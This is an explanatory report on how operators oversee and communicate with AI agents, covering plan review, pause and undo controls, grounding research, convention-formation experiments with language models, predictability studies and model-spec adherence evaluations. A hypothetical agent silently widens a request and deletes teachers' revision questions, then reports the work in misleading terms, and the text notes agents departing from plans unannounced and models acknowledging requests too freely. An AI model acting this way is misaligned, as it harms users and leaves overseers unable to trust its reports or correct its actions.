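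There are still good reasons to expect people to read plans more carefully than prompts to approve single commands. A plan usually arrives before the agent has done much work, when a correction takes only one sentence. It describes the job in terms of the operator's goal, which the operator knows better than anyone, whereas a single command can be hard to judge without knowing why the agent wants to run it. Prompts also interrupt work already under way, and approving is the fastest way to resume it. Counts of approvals and rejections cannot show which of these reasons matters most.

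Both requests use much the same interface, which matters for the fourth step. In each, the operator reads some text and answers yes or no. The requests differ in what the question is about and when it comes. Product designers control part of this, because they can write rules about which actions require permission. But reviewing a plan saves attention only if the plan includes the decisions that matter and the agent then follows it. If the agent departs from the plan without telling the operator, the review doesn't cover what the agent did.

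Pilots have a similar complaint. One remark that Woods and Sarter collected was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." Woods and Sarter use researcher Earl Wiener's term *clumsy automation* for systems that help most when the operator has little to do and demand the most attention when the operator is busy. An interface can make each demand quicker to deal with, but something still has to judge whether the operator is free.

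### The case for better controls

Controls still matter. A plan view lets the operator catch a misunderstanding before it wastes an hour of work. A pause button limits the damage once work has started, and undo makes it less risky to let the agent try something. Take-over controls let the operator do by hand what would be tedious to explain.

A choice of controls also lets people manage their own attention. In the simulator experiment by Sarter and Woods, nearly all the experienced pilots used a simple panel of knobs and buttons for a manoeuvre at low altitude, where they could not spare the attention to look down and type. For an unplanned descent at 29,000 feet, 79% of them programmed the computer instead, because they had time. Most of the pilots who were just finishing their training did the opposite in both cases. The controls let pilots choose a method that suited the situation, but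 they had to learn from experience when to use each one.

Regulators could require some of these controls by law, as Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose. They examined 22 agentic systems and identified six features that rules could cover:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions;
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it;
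- a "watch mode" for sensitive places such as banking sites, in which the user must supervise and the agent collects less information;
- rules that users write themselves, for example about which actions need approval;
- a memory that users can inspect and edit;
- a display showing that the agent is confined to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and whether that sandbox is still intact.

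Laws in the US, the UK, the EU and Canada already require marketing emails to include a one-click unsubscribe button, which is worthless unless the sender then stops sending emails. The strength of the proposal is that a rule about an interface element can force a change in the function underneath it. If users must be able to delete an entry from an agent's memory, the developer has to build an agent that stops using that entry.

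Feng and colleagues would start with the features that developers have least commercial reason to provide. Many developers already show their agents' reasoning voluntarily, but few tell users the state of the sandbox. The researchers would also have outside evaluators verify that each control works as expected. Their proposal is based on an analysis of designs, and they did not measure whether the six features make anyone safer.

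The proposal also lists ways it could fail. The reasoning on the screen may not match the process that produced the agent's actions. A pause button helps only if the agent halts cleanly and handles unfinished work sensibly. People assigned to watch the agent may stop paying attention, and a badly chosen measure could make a broken sandbox look sound. Most of these problems lie in the underlying system or the person watching it, so the proposal is closer to Klein's position than its title suggests. It treats the interface as the means by which a regulator can influence the system, but a regulator that checked only for the presence of a button would miss these problems.

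### Which costs can an interface cut?

A better interface can make it easier to find information and act on it, but it helps less with anticipating what an agent will do, correcting it and answering its questions.

| Cost to the operator | What an interface can do | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what happened | Bring scattered information together and name it clearly | Keep an accurate record |
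| Stopping or reversing work | Put pause and undo within easy reach | Halt cleanly, and take care over steps that nobody can undo |
| Anticipating the next action | Show the plan and the current behaviour | Act regularly enough to learn from, and keep to the plan |
| Correcting work in progress | Allow direct edits, and let the operator mark how far they apply | Tell a correction from separate work, and leave both intact |
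| Answering requests | Group them and make the stakes plain | Ask when the answer matters and the operator can give it |

It is uncertain how much depends on the interface and how much on the agent's behaviour. Feary and colleagues changed the display and left the automation alone. Son and colleagues changed the agent's behaviour and its controls together. Neither study improved the agent's behaviour while keeping the interface the same, which would show directly how much a change in behaviour helps.

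The kind of trouble operators have is a fair guide to where to start. If an agent behaves consistently but its operators still cannot tell what it is doing, the display is the first thing to fix, and the MD-11 result suggests the gain could be large. Another panel will only add reading for operators who can already see what the agent is doing but have given up correcting it, as some of the designers had.

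## How do a person and an agent build common ground?

The designers who gave up correcting their agent could not tell whether it would treat an edit as a correction. Two people talking face a similar problem, since neither can see what the other has understood. They solve it through *grounding*, the process of exchanging evidence to establish that they have understood something well enough for their purpose.

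### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. He had not succeeded in asking the question when he first said it, because she had not yet understood him.

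A listener may fail to notice that anyone spoke, hear speech but not catch the words, catch the words but miss the meaning, or understand. The man could tell from the woman's reply which part of his question to repair.

People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh", steady attention or a next remark that fits, and do not take silence as proof. The next remark is especially informative because it shows how the listener interpreted the words. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a Marx Brothers joke. A woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish, so she knows at once that he has misunderstood.

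People stop confirming that they understand each other once they reach the *grounding criterion*, when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Confirmations don't go on forever, because a listener can accept a remark by following it with a fitting one, which needs no separate acceptance. The criterion is stricter for some purposes than others. Callers to British directory enquiries read the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, but people don't repeat gossip back in this way. Two people may also disagree about the criterion, as when a father keeps testing a five-year-old who thinks he already understands the game.

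When an operator gives an agent a job, the agent's next turn may be an hour of work. That work is excellent evidence of how the agent interpreted the request, but it comes late and the operator has to read it.

### Eleven costs

People constantly blurt out half-formed descriptions and let their partners finish them. An older principle, that speakers should put in just enough effort to be understood, doesn't account for this, because it implies saying things once and properly. Clark and Brennan explain it with the principle of *least collaborative effort*, which says that people try to minimise the combined work they do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. A rough description followed by a quick correction often takes less work than a perfect description.

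The medium affects which parts of building common ground take effort. Clark and Brennan compare media by whether the parties share a place, can see and hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, can both send at once, keep their turns in order, and can review old messages and revise new ones before sending them. Of these properties, email has only the ability to review and revise messages.

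An exchange with an agent can change medium. It resembles typed chat while the operator watches, with quick replies in a fixed order, and is closer to email once the operator leaves for a meeting. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding, and the right-hand column extends their list to agents.

| Cost | What it covers | In a text exchange with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning a message | The operator has to put unstated habits and limits into words |
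| Production | Speaking or typing it | Typing for the operator, almost nothing for the agent |
| Reception | Listening, reading or waiting | High for the operator when the agent writes at length |
| Understanding | Working out what it means | Higher when the operator returns and has forgotten the context |
| Start-up | Getting the other's attention | Low for the operator, high for an agent whose operator is away |
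| Delay | Pausing to plan or revise | Low while drafting, but an unanswered question can stall the job |
| Asynchrony | Losing precise timing | A comment may arrive after the agent has moved on |
| Speaker change | Passing the turn | Low in chat, high during a long run |
| Display | Pointing and showing | The operator has to describe a spot on the page or send a screenshot |
| Fault | The consequences of a mistake | Grows as the agent builds on the mistake |
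| Repair | Putting it right | A sentence at the start, perhaps hours later on |

Speakers bear the first two costs, listeners bear the next two, and both bear the rest. When two people communicate, a long message is tiring to write and to read, so both benefit from keeping it short. An agent can write a thousand words with almost no effort, but the operator still has to read them.

Reducing one kind of effort can also increase another. When messages don't arrive as they are produced, repairs that depend on the other party take a lot of effort, so it is better to revise before sending. This is a good reason to write a careful request before a long unattended run. In a live exchange, a rough request may be better, provided the agent's response exposes any misunderstanding.

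### How shared history saves words

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured how much effort common ground can save. They seated the two Stanford students in each pair on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

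Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 by the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures overall. One director's description of a figure went from "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" to "the ice skater".

Practice at describing tangrams is unlikely to explain why directors used fewer words. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point to earlier experiments in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could reply. Their own data also count against the idea that directors needed fewer words because fewer cards remained. On the first trial, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words per position from the first card to the last. On the sixth, when the pairs were relying on names they had already agreed on, descriptions shrank by only 0.4 words per position, even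 though just as many cards were being eliminated.

"The ice skater" would have been a poor description on the first trial, but it worked on the sixth because the matcher had already accepted a longer version. An operator and an agent that work together every day should be able to save effort in the same way.

### Do language models develop a shared shorthand?

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching game with photographs of baskets, which have no obvious individual names. Their 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2 as director and matcher, and each pair matched 12 baskets over four rounds by typing freely. Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90% correct and used fewer words as the rounds went on. When GPT-5.2 directed another copy of itself, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. These pairs began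 with about three times as many words as the human pairs and did not reduce that number. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. Some human matchers asked clarifying questions at first, then apparently gave up.

The model may have lost some accuracy because it couldn't see the pictures from earlier rounds. The researchers showed it only the current round's picture, to match what a person could see, but a person remembers the earlier baskets, while the model had only the text of earlier rounds. In a follow-up with pairs of identical models, Zeng, Paige and colleagues also supplied the earlier pictures, and accuracy stayed high (*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, 2026).

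Wordiness was harder to reduce. The follow-up compared a prompt that asked for informative but concise messages with one that bluntly ordered the model to keep shortening its descriptions. GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710 words a round with the first prompt and 76% fewer with the second. With the second prompt, their descriptions of all 12 baskets shrank from 59 words in the first round to 33 in the fifth, less than three words per basket, with 97.5% correct. The two prompts also differed in format and in their rules for interaction, so the order to be brief may not explain the whole difference. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models were following an instruction, not discovering for themselves that shared history let them say less.

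Operators might not care about the reason, as long as the messages are short and understandable. According to Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, making messages understandable is harder than making them short. In their version of the tangram game, partners took turns as director and described each of ten figures five times. The matcher had to pick a figure without asking questions, and both partners then saw whether the choice was right.

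Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% correct and cut their messages from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 models rose from 56% to 99%, but their messages stayed at nearly 60 words. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. The researchers then told GPT-5 to be brief and use analogies like "leaping dancer", as people do. In mixed pairs, messages became as short as those between people, but accuracy remained well below that of human pairs. Pairs of GPT-5 models given the same prompt were brief and accurate.

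GPT-5 could settle on names, but less well with people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of seeing a figure before they can agree what to call it. Seeing things similarly could matter less for a coding agent, since files and functions already have names, than for an agent working with a designer who asks for a page to feel "lighter".

Training can help a model build common ground with a person. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models to describe pictures by rewarding successful communication and penalising long messages. Over a game with human listeners, the model's messages became 41% shorter while success rose by 16%. By the fourth appearance of a photograph, people responded 52% faster than they did to a model that had not adapted. This shows only half of a conversation, because the model always described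 and the person always listened. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) obtained better conventions by training on examples from human conversations, without using the matching game itself. These results suggest that developers can train models to avoid needless length.

### Saying "done" over the wrong puzzle

A model can repeat its partner's words without keeping track of their shared work. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) therefore distinguish grounding acts, such as clarifying, repairing and accepting, from common ground that makes joint action succeed.

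In the puzzle task, a Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, but cannot see the target. After a practice round, each pair solves four puzzles that use the same pieces in new arrangements, so any names they agree on remain useful. In half the pairs, the Helper also receives a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sends a message.

Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, ten in each combination of role and view. The researchers counted exact solutions, words and turns, and recorded the names each partner used for the pieces. They used GPT-5.2 to label the grounding acts.

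Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles than pairs without it, but neither group improved significantly with practice. With the shared view, human Helpers used fewer words as they went along, while GPT-4.1 in the same role did not. The partners had few names in common, and the number fell over time. People adopted the piece numbers that GPT-4.1 introduced, such as "ID16", which they then had to remember or look up.

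Without a shared view, people in earlier studies talked more to make up for what they couldn't see. But these pairs clarified and repaired less, and mostly accepted what the other said. People may have stopped asking because asking achieved so little. In one logged session, a person placed a piece and asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board, then gave the next instruction. In another session, a person had GPT-4.1 rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

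A count of acceptances would have made these conversations look smooth. The unsolved puzzles show that many of the acceptances were worthless.

A pair can also solve a puzzle without common ground, because a Helper who can see the board can fix mistakes by eye. Improvement from one puzzle to the next would be better evidence, but the pairs didn't improve. The study also had no human pairs to compare them with, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Poelitz and colleagues expect other models to behave differently, so the task is more useful for testing newer agents than the scores are for describing them.

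### The price of a silent assumption

Suppose the builder of the worksheet generator asks the agent to remove duplicate questions. The builder means questions that appear twice on the same worksheet. The agent assumes the request covers the whole collection and deletes every question that has already appeared on another worksheet, including those that some teachers repeat on purpose for revision.

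The misunderstanding is easy to fix before the agent starts. The agent could ask "Within each worksheet, or across all of them?" and the builder could answer in a few words. It could also state its assumption in the plan, where the builder would have to read only one more sentence.

Instead, the agent reports an hour later that it has removed 140 duplicate questions. The builder takes this as confirmation, but the report only repeats the word that caused the misunderstanding. Clark and Brennan describe repetition as a way to check telephone numbers and spellings, where the exact words matter. To check that they mean the same person or thing, people often offer a different description. If the agent had reported removing 140 questions that also appeared on earlier worksheets, the builder would probably have spotted the mistake.

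Two weeks later, a teacher complains that half of a revision worksheet is missing. The builder has to work out what the agent did, separate the wrong deletions from the right ones, and restore the questions without undoing two weeks of later edits. Someone also has to warn the teachers who printed the faulty version. Fixing the results of the three-word answer takes a day's work, some of it by people who never spoke to the agent.

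An agent also needs a rule for when a question is worth asking, because asking about every ambiguous word would annoy its user. But the assistants in early logs hardly asked at all. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between users and assistants based on OpenAI models. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. Users asked follow-up questions about 16 times as often as the models did.

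These figures compare users with assistants, who have different jobs. The people who played assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, but they differed from the models in other ways. Users asked follow-up questions only about 1.7 times as often as these human assistants did. The human assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 5% of turns, against 45% for the models, and users had to correct them in 3% of turns, against 18% for the models. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a low rate of clarifying questions is not a fault in itself. An assistant may need few of them if it answers only what it has understood and then checks what the user wants next.

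Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In one set of logs, 12% of opening turns showed signs of trouble, but after one such turn, the chance of another was 30%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, although a difficult request could cause them all.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test of 1,740 real requests, some of which called for a question and some for a direct answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 correctly handled 96% of the requests that called for an answer, but asked the right kind of question for only 2% of the rest. Adding a separate program that predicted when to ask raised one small model's overall score to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the unaided models. The small model could evidently ask suitable questions when prompted, so much of its difficulty was in recognising when to ask.

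### When a conversation goes wrong

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested how 15 models handle this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. A user simulated by a language model revealed at most one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, including programming and database queries, the average score fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% when it came in pieces.

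In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The last fact given is that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before receiving it will give three hours. The right answer is five, because eight of each hour's 20 snowballs melt, leaving 12. The models tended to fill gaps with guesses, propose complete solutions too soon and then rely too heavily on them. An early answer would do little harm if the model started afresh when the last fact arrived.

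The models' best results fell only slightly, while the gap between their best and worst results grew a lot. The same model, given the same facts, might succeed in one conversation and fail in the next. An operator who has seen it succeed can't safely assume it will succeed again.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the performance loss to a mismatch between what a particular user means and what a model assumes the average user would mean. It also notes that the simulated users never corrected wrong assumptions. Adding a mediator that rewrites the user's messages to make the intent explicit recovered much of the lost performance.

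Real users make corrections in the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, so the fall to 65% may be too pessimistic for a conversation with an attentive person. Laban and Hayashi argue that real conversations are probably worse, because their simulated users always supplied all the necessary information in the end. Both points are reasonable, but during a long unattended run the operator is as passive as the simulated user. The agent may also lose some of what it and the operator agreed when it condenses its history into a summary. Today's models are far more capable than those in the original test, which date from 2025 or earlier, but they still cannot recover a fact that nobody has told them.

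### Can a system without beliefs share common ground?

Common ground, as Clark and Brennan define it, includes mutual beliefs. The builder and the agent must both take "duplicates" to mean repeats within a worksheet, and each must also believe that the other does, believe that the other believes it, and so on. If language models have no beliefs, they cannot meet this condition, and a builder who thinks the agent shares their understanding is mistaken.

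Shaikh and colleagues, who study grounding in language models, say that their terms describe how an interaction works and do not imply genuine understanding. Poelitz and colleagues doubt that mutual belief is a sensible aim for people and language models.

The functional reply begins with the fact that people can't hold an endless series of beliefs about each other either. They can instead base common ground on something both have access to, such as a spoken agreement, that gives each of them reason to think the other knows it too. A written conversation can do much the same for an operator and an agent. The operator needs their agreement to govern the agent's later actions. "Duplicates" should keep its agreed meaning next week, a correction to one worksheet should carry over to similar ones, and the agent should point out when a new request conflicts with an old decision. Anyone can test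 for these behaviors without settling whether the agent believes anything.

The GPT-5 pairs in the tangram game formed stable conventions, which gives this reply some support. Either these models can represent a partner's state of mind, or conventions don't require it. Jones and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and either would be enough for an operator's purposes.

The functional reply is the better guide to design, but the objection contains a useful warning. When a colleague says "I see", we assume they have understood and will act on that understanding. Shaikh and colleagues found that models acknowledged requests too freely, which gave users a false sense of being understood. The builder would learn more by asking the agent to list the first five questions it plans to delete than by asking whether it has understood.

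## What makes an agent predictable to the person working with it?

If an agent lists the first five questions it plans to delete, the builder can check that one job. To plan a week of jobs, the builder has to anticipate what the agent will do without asking each time. Klein and colleagues mean this kind of anticipation when they ask for mutual predictability, but in everyday use "predictable" also covers two other properties.

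An agent is *consistent* if it does the same thing in the same situation, and *reliable* if it does the job properly nearly every time. Whether a particular person *anticipates* it correctly is a separate matter. Each of these can occur without the other two:

- An agent drops the line breaks from every question longer than 200 characters. It is consistent, but it spoils worksheets, and a builder who has tried it only on short questions has no reason to expect this.
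- An agent always delivers a working PDF export, but it edits the style sheet one day and replaces the PDF library the next. It is reliable but not consistent, and the builder can't tell which files it will change.
- An agent keeps the line breaks on about half of its runs. It is neither consistent nor reliable, but a builder who has watched 20 runs expects exactly this and opens every PDF.

A builder who expects half of an agent's runs to fail can set aside time for checking, but still has to check every run because they can't predict which ones will fail. How much detail an operator needs to predict depends on what they have to plan. Most builders wouldn't care whether the agent edits the style sheet or replaces the library, but a colleague working on the same style sheet that afternoon would.

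Two people can also hold different mental models of the same agent. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a research workshop proposal, gives the example of a coding agent and a .gitignore file. This file lists the files that Git, a program that tracks versions of code, should leave out of the shared record, and developers often use it to keep passwords private. A user who believes that the agent can't read the listed files may send sensitive data to an outside company without realising it. Even if the agent is perfectly consistent, its behaviour could surprise this user but not a colleague who knows how it works.

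### Guessing how a feed works

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) argues that the complexity of a system's machinery doesn't affect whether people can predict its behavior. Designers often assume that only simple systems are predictable. But most people could guess whether a language model would classify a given post as political, even though nobody can follow its billions of parameters.

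Their theory starts from how people form a mental model. They notice what a system responds to, combine what they have noticed into an idea, and apply the idea to new cases. An algorithm needs one property for each of these steps:

- It is *available* if its concept comes to mind easily in that setting.
- It is *compact* if a person can hold the concept as a single idea. Likes, views and retweets can count as one idea, because people group them as "engagement".
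- It is *aligned* if it applies the concept as the person would.

According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it has all three properties. Whether it has them depends on the audience. For example, a ranking based on US hate speech law might be compact for a specialist in free-speech law, but not for most other people.

To test this, the researchers built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and assigned each of 1,250 people in the United States to one of them, about 50 per algorithm. Participants first studied a feed for at least a minute. It began with six posts that the algorithm ranked high and six that it ranked low, and they could ask for more. Nobody told them what the algorithm did. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher, first in ten practice questions with feedback and then in 30 test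 questions without it. They earned a small bonus for each correct test answer beyond 15, the number expected from guessing.

People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm had all three properties and 54% of the time otherwise, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of the five algorithms with all three properties and 61.6% on the easiest of the other 20. No single property or pair of properties significantly improved accuracy.

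| What the feed ranked by | Missing property | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | None | At least 79.6% |
| Writing quality, as rated by GPT-4o | None | At least 79.6% |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | Available | At most 60% |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Compact | At most 60% |
| Number of likes, with random errors added | Aligned | Just over 60% |

### Why a comma count failed and a language model passed

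Counting commas is a very simple rule, and the algorithm followed it exactly, but people failed to predict the ranking because they were not looking at punctuation. Among participants whose feed did not use likes, views or retweets, 44% still thought it did. People did better with the writing-quality ranking, even though it came from a far more complicated system, because their own idea of good writing agreed well enough with GPT-4o's ratings.

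The difficulty was nearly always in finding the concept. Only 133 participants described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of them had an algorithm with all three properties. Participants whose description completely matched their algorithm chose the right post 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong.

Random errors made the concept harder to find as well as to apply. One participant, whose feed ranked factual-sounding posts above opinion with errors mixed in, correctly guessed "news versus opinion" at first but then abandoned the idea. An operator could make the same mistake. If an agent usually tests the PDF export but sometimes doesn't, the builder may drop a correct theory about when it runs the test.

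Some people also predicted well for the wrong reason. One participant always put the shorter post on top and scored 87%, because post length happened to be correlated in this collection with what the algorithm actually used, the ratio of likes, retweets and views. In all, 8% of participants scored 80% or more while describing a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one. A builder who has predicted an agent correctly for a month may also be relying on a coincidental pattern, which will fail when the agent's jobs change.

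### How far the result carries

The experiment is large, the researchers registered their hypothesis in advance, and the gap between the groups is wide, so it is good evidence that consistency and simplicity are not enough to make a system predictable. The stronger claim that these three properties are enough is less certain.

One reason is that the researchers decided for themselves which algorithms had which properties. They classed comma counting as unavailable because commas don't stand out or come to mind on social media. That is sensible, but it makes the prediction nearly circular, since a feature is classed as unavailable because people tend to miss it. Popowski and colleagues suggest a better way to measure availability by showing people a feed and counting how often they name the relevant feature. Doing that with a separate group before the experiment would have made the test much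 stricter. The yes-or-no labels also hide differences of degree, as people predicted the ranking by likes significantly better than any of the other four algorithms with all three properties.

The questions were also easy in one respect, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Two people who broadly agree about good writing will agree about such a pair, but may well disagree about two posts from the middle.

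The most important caveat for operators is that the study tested feed algorithms, which only ranked posts and never changed during the study, whereas an agent takes actions that alter the situation it acts in next. The researchers also warn that predicting when a system will make a mistake is a different task, which often requires some knowledge of how the system works inside. A builder deciding whether to open a PDF needs to make this second kind of prediction.

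### The same job, run again

Small inconsistencies add up over a long run. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions during a run and takes its usual option 97% of the time at each one. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the whole run follows the usual course is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Many departures would be harmless, such as a different variable name, but choosing a different PDF library at the third decision could affect everything after it.

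An average score can hide how unpredictable an agent is. For example, two agents could each average 80% on the same ten tasks. A steady agent always completes the same eight, while an erratic one has an 80% chance of completing each task. If each task is run five times, the steady agent will complete eight of them on every run. The erratic agent can be expected to do so for only about three, since 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. Once the builder knows which two tasks the steady agent fails, they can check only those, but they have to check all of the erratic agent's work.

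To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to run each task several times and report the results for each task. Laban and Hayashi's tests of conversation repeated the same material, and the drop they found was mostly of the erratic kind.

Repeated runs measure consistency only in identical situations, which operators rarely meet. By the time the builder asks for a second export fix, the code has changed and the request is worded differently. The builder needs the agent to be consistent across jobs that the builder considers similar. An agent that handles short and long questions differently may be following its own rule exactly, but it looks erratic to a builder who sees no relevant difference between them.

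### When a clear goal calls for an unexpected move

A person can predict an agent's behaviour from a rule or a goal, but someone watching an agent work often has to infer its goal from its behaviour. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that a robot's movements can make one of these inferences easier and the other harder.

In their terms, motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For example, neat handwriting in a private diary would be legible but not predictable, because people don't expect diaries to be written neatly.

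The two conflict when several goals are possible. Suppose a robot reaches for a green cup that stands 20 cm to the right of a blue one. Its hand starts 60 cm back, level with the midpoint between them. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who expects the robot to move efficiently. If efficiency means taking a short path, and the observer thinks both cups equally likely at the start, the odds at any moment depend on how far the hand still has to go to each cup:

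**odds on green = exp((distance to blue − distance to green) / s)**

Here *s* is a length that sets how strongly the observer expects short paths. The smaller it is, the less the observer expects a given detour. As an example, we can set *s* to 5 cm and compare a straight path with one that first swings out to a point 15 cm to the right and 20 cm forward.

| Path to the green cup | Total length | Distance to green and blue after 25 cm | Observer's confidence in green |
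|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 61 cm | 35.8 cm and 38.1 cm | 61% |
| Swinging right first | 65 cm | 40.3 cm and 47.2 cm | 80% |

The swing makes the goal much clearer than the straight path does at the same stage of the movement. But an observer who already knew the goal would expect the straight path. In the model, a path's probability falls exponentially as its length grows, so this observer would consider the swing only about 0.4 times as likely as the straight path. The better path therefore depends on whether the observer already knows the goal.

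A planner that maximises legibility can make a robot harder to understand. Dragan and Srinivasa found that some unexpected movement is often necessary to convey a goal, but that beyond a certain point it confuses people and makes them less confident about what the robot is doing. They therefore limited how far the planner could depart from the expected path. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that even a robot with an obvious target can surprise people by jittering or changing its plan abruptly.

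### Eighteen people making tea

The distinction also matters in live work. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, both kinds of motion worked equally well because the direct path already showed the goal.

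The gain in total task time was smaller and not significant, partly because some people guessed the cup early but then spent time looking back at the robot to make sure.

Questionnaires can be misleading measures of predictability. The participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called the direct motion inefficient. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 16 people which motion they would expect from the robot, without giving them a task that depended on guessing its goal, and about 70% of their choices were for the direct motion. Working with the robot had apparently led the original participants to believe they would have expected the motion that was easiest to work with. An operator who calls an agent predictable may similarly mean only that it is pleasant to work with.

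These studies tested short reaching movements in a laboratory, not software agents, but the conflict carries over easily. If the worksheet agent goes directly to the preview code, its first few minutes look the same whether it intends to fix one output or both. If it starts by exporting a faulty PDF, a watching builder can see that it has understood the whole request, even if this isn't the fastest way to begin. A builder who has left for a meeting won't see that early signal, so for unattended work it matters more that the agent does what the builder would expect from the request.

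### Can a published document tell people what to expect?

Popowski's participants had to work out each rule from examples. They could presumably have predicted a feed easily if someone had told them that it counted commas. Developers can help people in the same way by publishing a description of how they intend their models to behave. Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so at the time.

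OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind the company's Model Spec, which contains a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults. Users and businesses that build on the model can override the defaults but not the hard rules. The defaults are there partly to let people anticipate the model's behaviour without writing detailed instructions every time. OpenAI also lists "legibility" among its criteria for success, but uses the word differently from the roboticists. It wants people to form accurate expectations of the model and to be able to point to a passage in the Spec when the model surprises them.

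The Model Spec makes some of an agent's behavior easy to predict. It ranks instructions by their source, so a business's instructions normally take priority over a user's. Suppose a business sets up a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The ranking is simple and leaves little room for dispute, so a reader who knows it can predict that the chatbot should write one.

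The guidance on side effects matters most to someone supervising an agent, but it is harder to use. Under it, the model should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and prevent unpleasant surprises, while balancing all this against finishing the job quickly and well. These considerations are reasonable, but a builder who has read them all still can't tell whether the agent will replace the PDF library without asking. The change is easy to reverse, which favours going ahead, but it could surprise the builder. In Popowski's terms, the considerations are available but not compact, because they don't combine into one idea the builder could use to predict what the agent will do.

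Readers also can't tell from the document whether the current model already behaves as described. OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of what its models do. The company says training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. The model's behaviour may also change with updates or with what it remembers about a user.

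### How closely do models follow their documents?

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers with automatically generated test cases and used language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, following an earlier version of Anthropic's document 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's document but scored lower on some important points, such as avoiding political manipulation.

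OpenAI later published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It uses 596 short conversations, written with help from AI models, to cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the Spec.

| Model | Share of answers that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
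| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, although Guo and Wolfe note that older models were at some disadvantage because the document had changed since they were trained. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise in real use, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that the model misbehaves in 13% of ordinary conversations.

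The test has two gaps as a way to predict how agents will behave. It covers only text conversations in simple, everyday situations, and the company tests agents in separate evaluations that it has not included here. The test also doesn't measure consistency. The grader scored each answer five times, and the evaluators used the middle score to reduce grading errors. Because all five scores are for the same answer, the 87% result doesn't show whether the model would answer the same question similarly next time.

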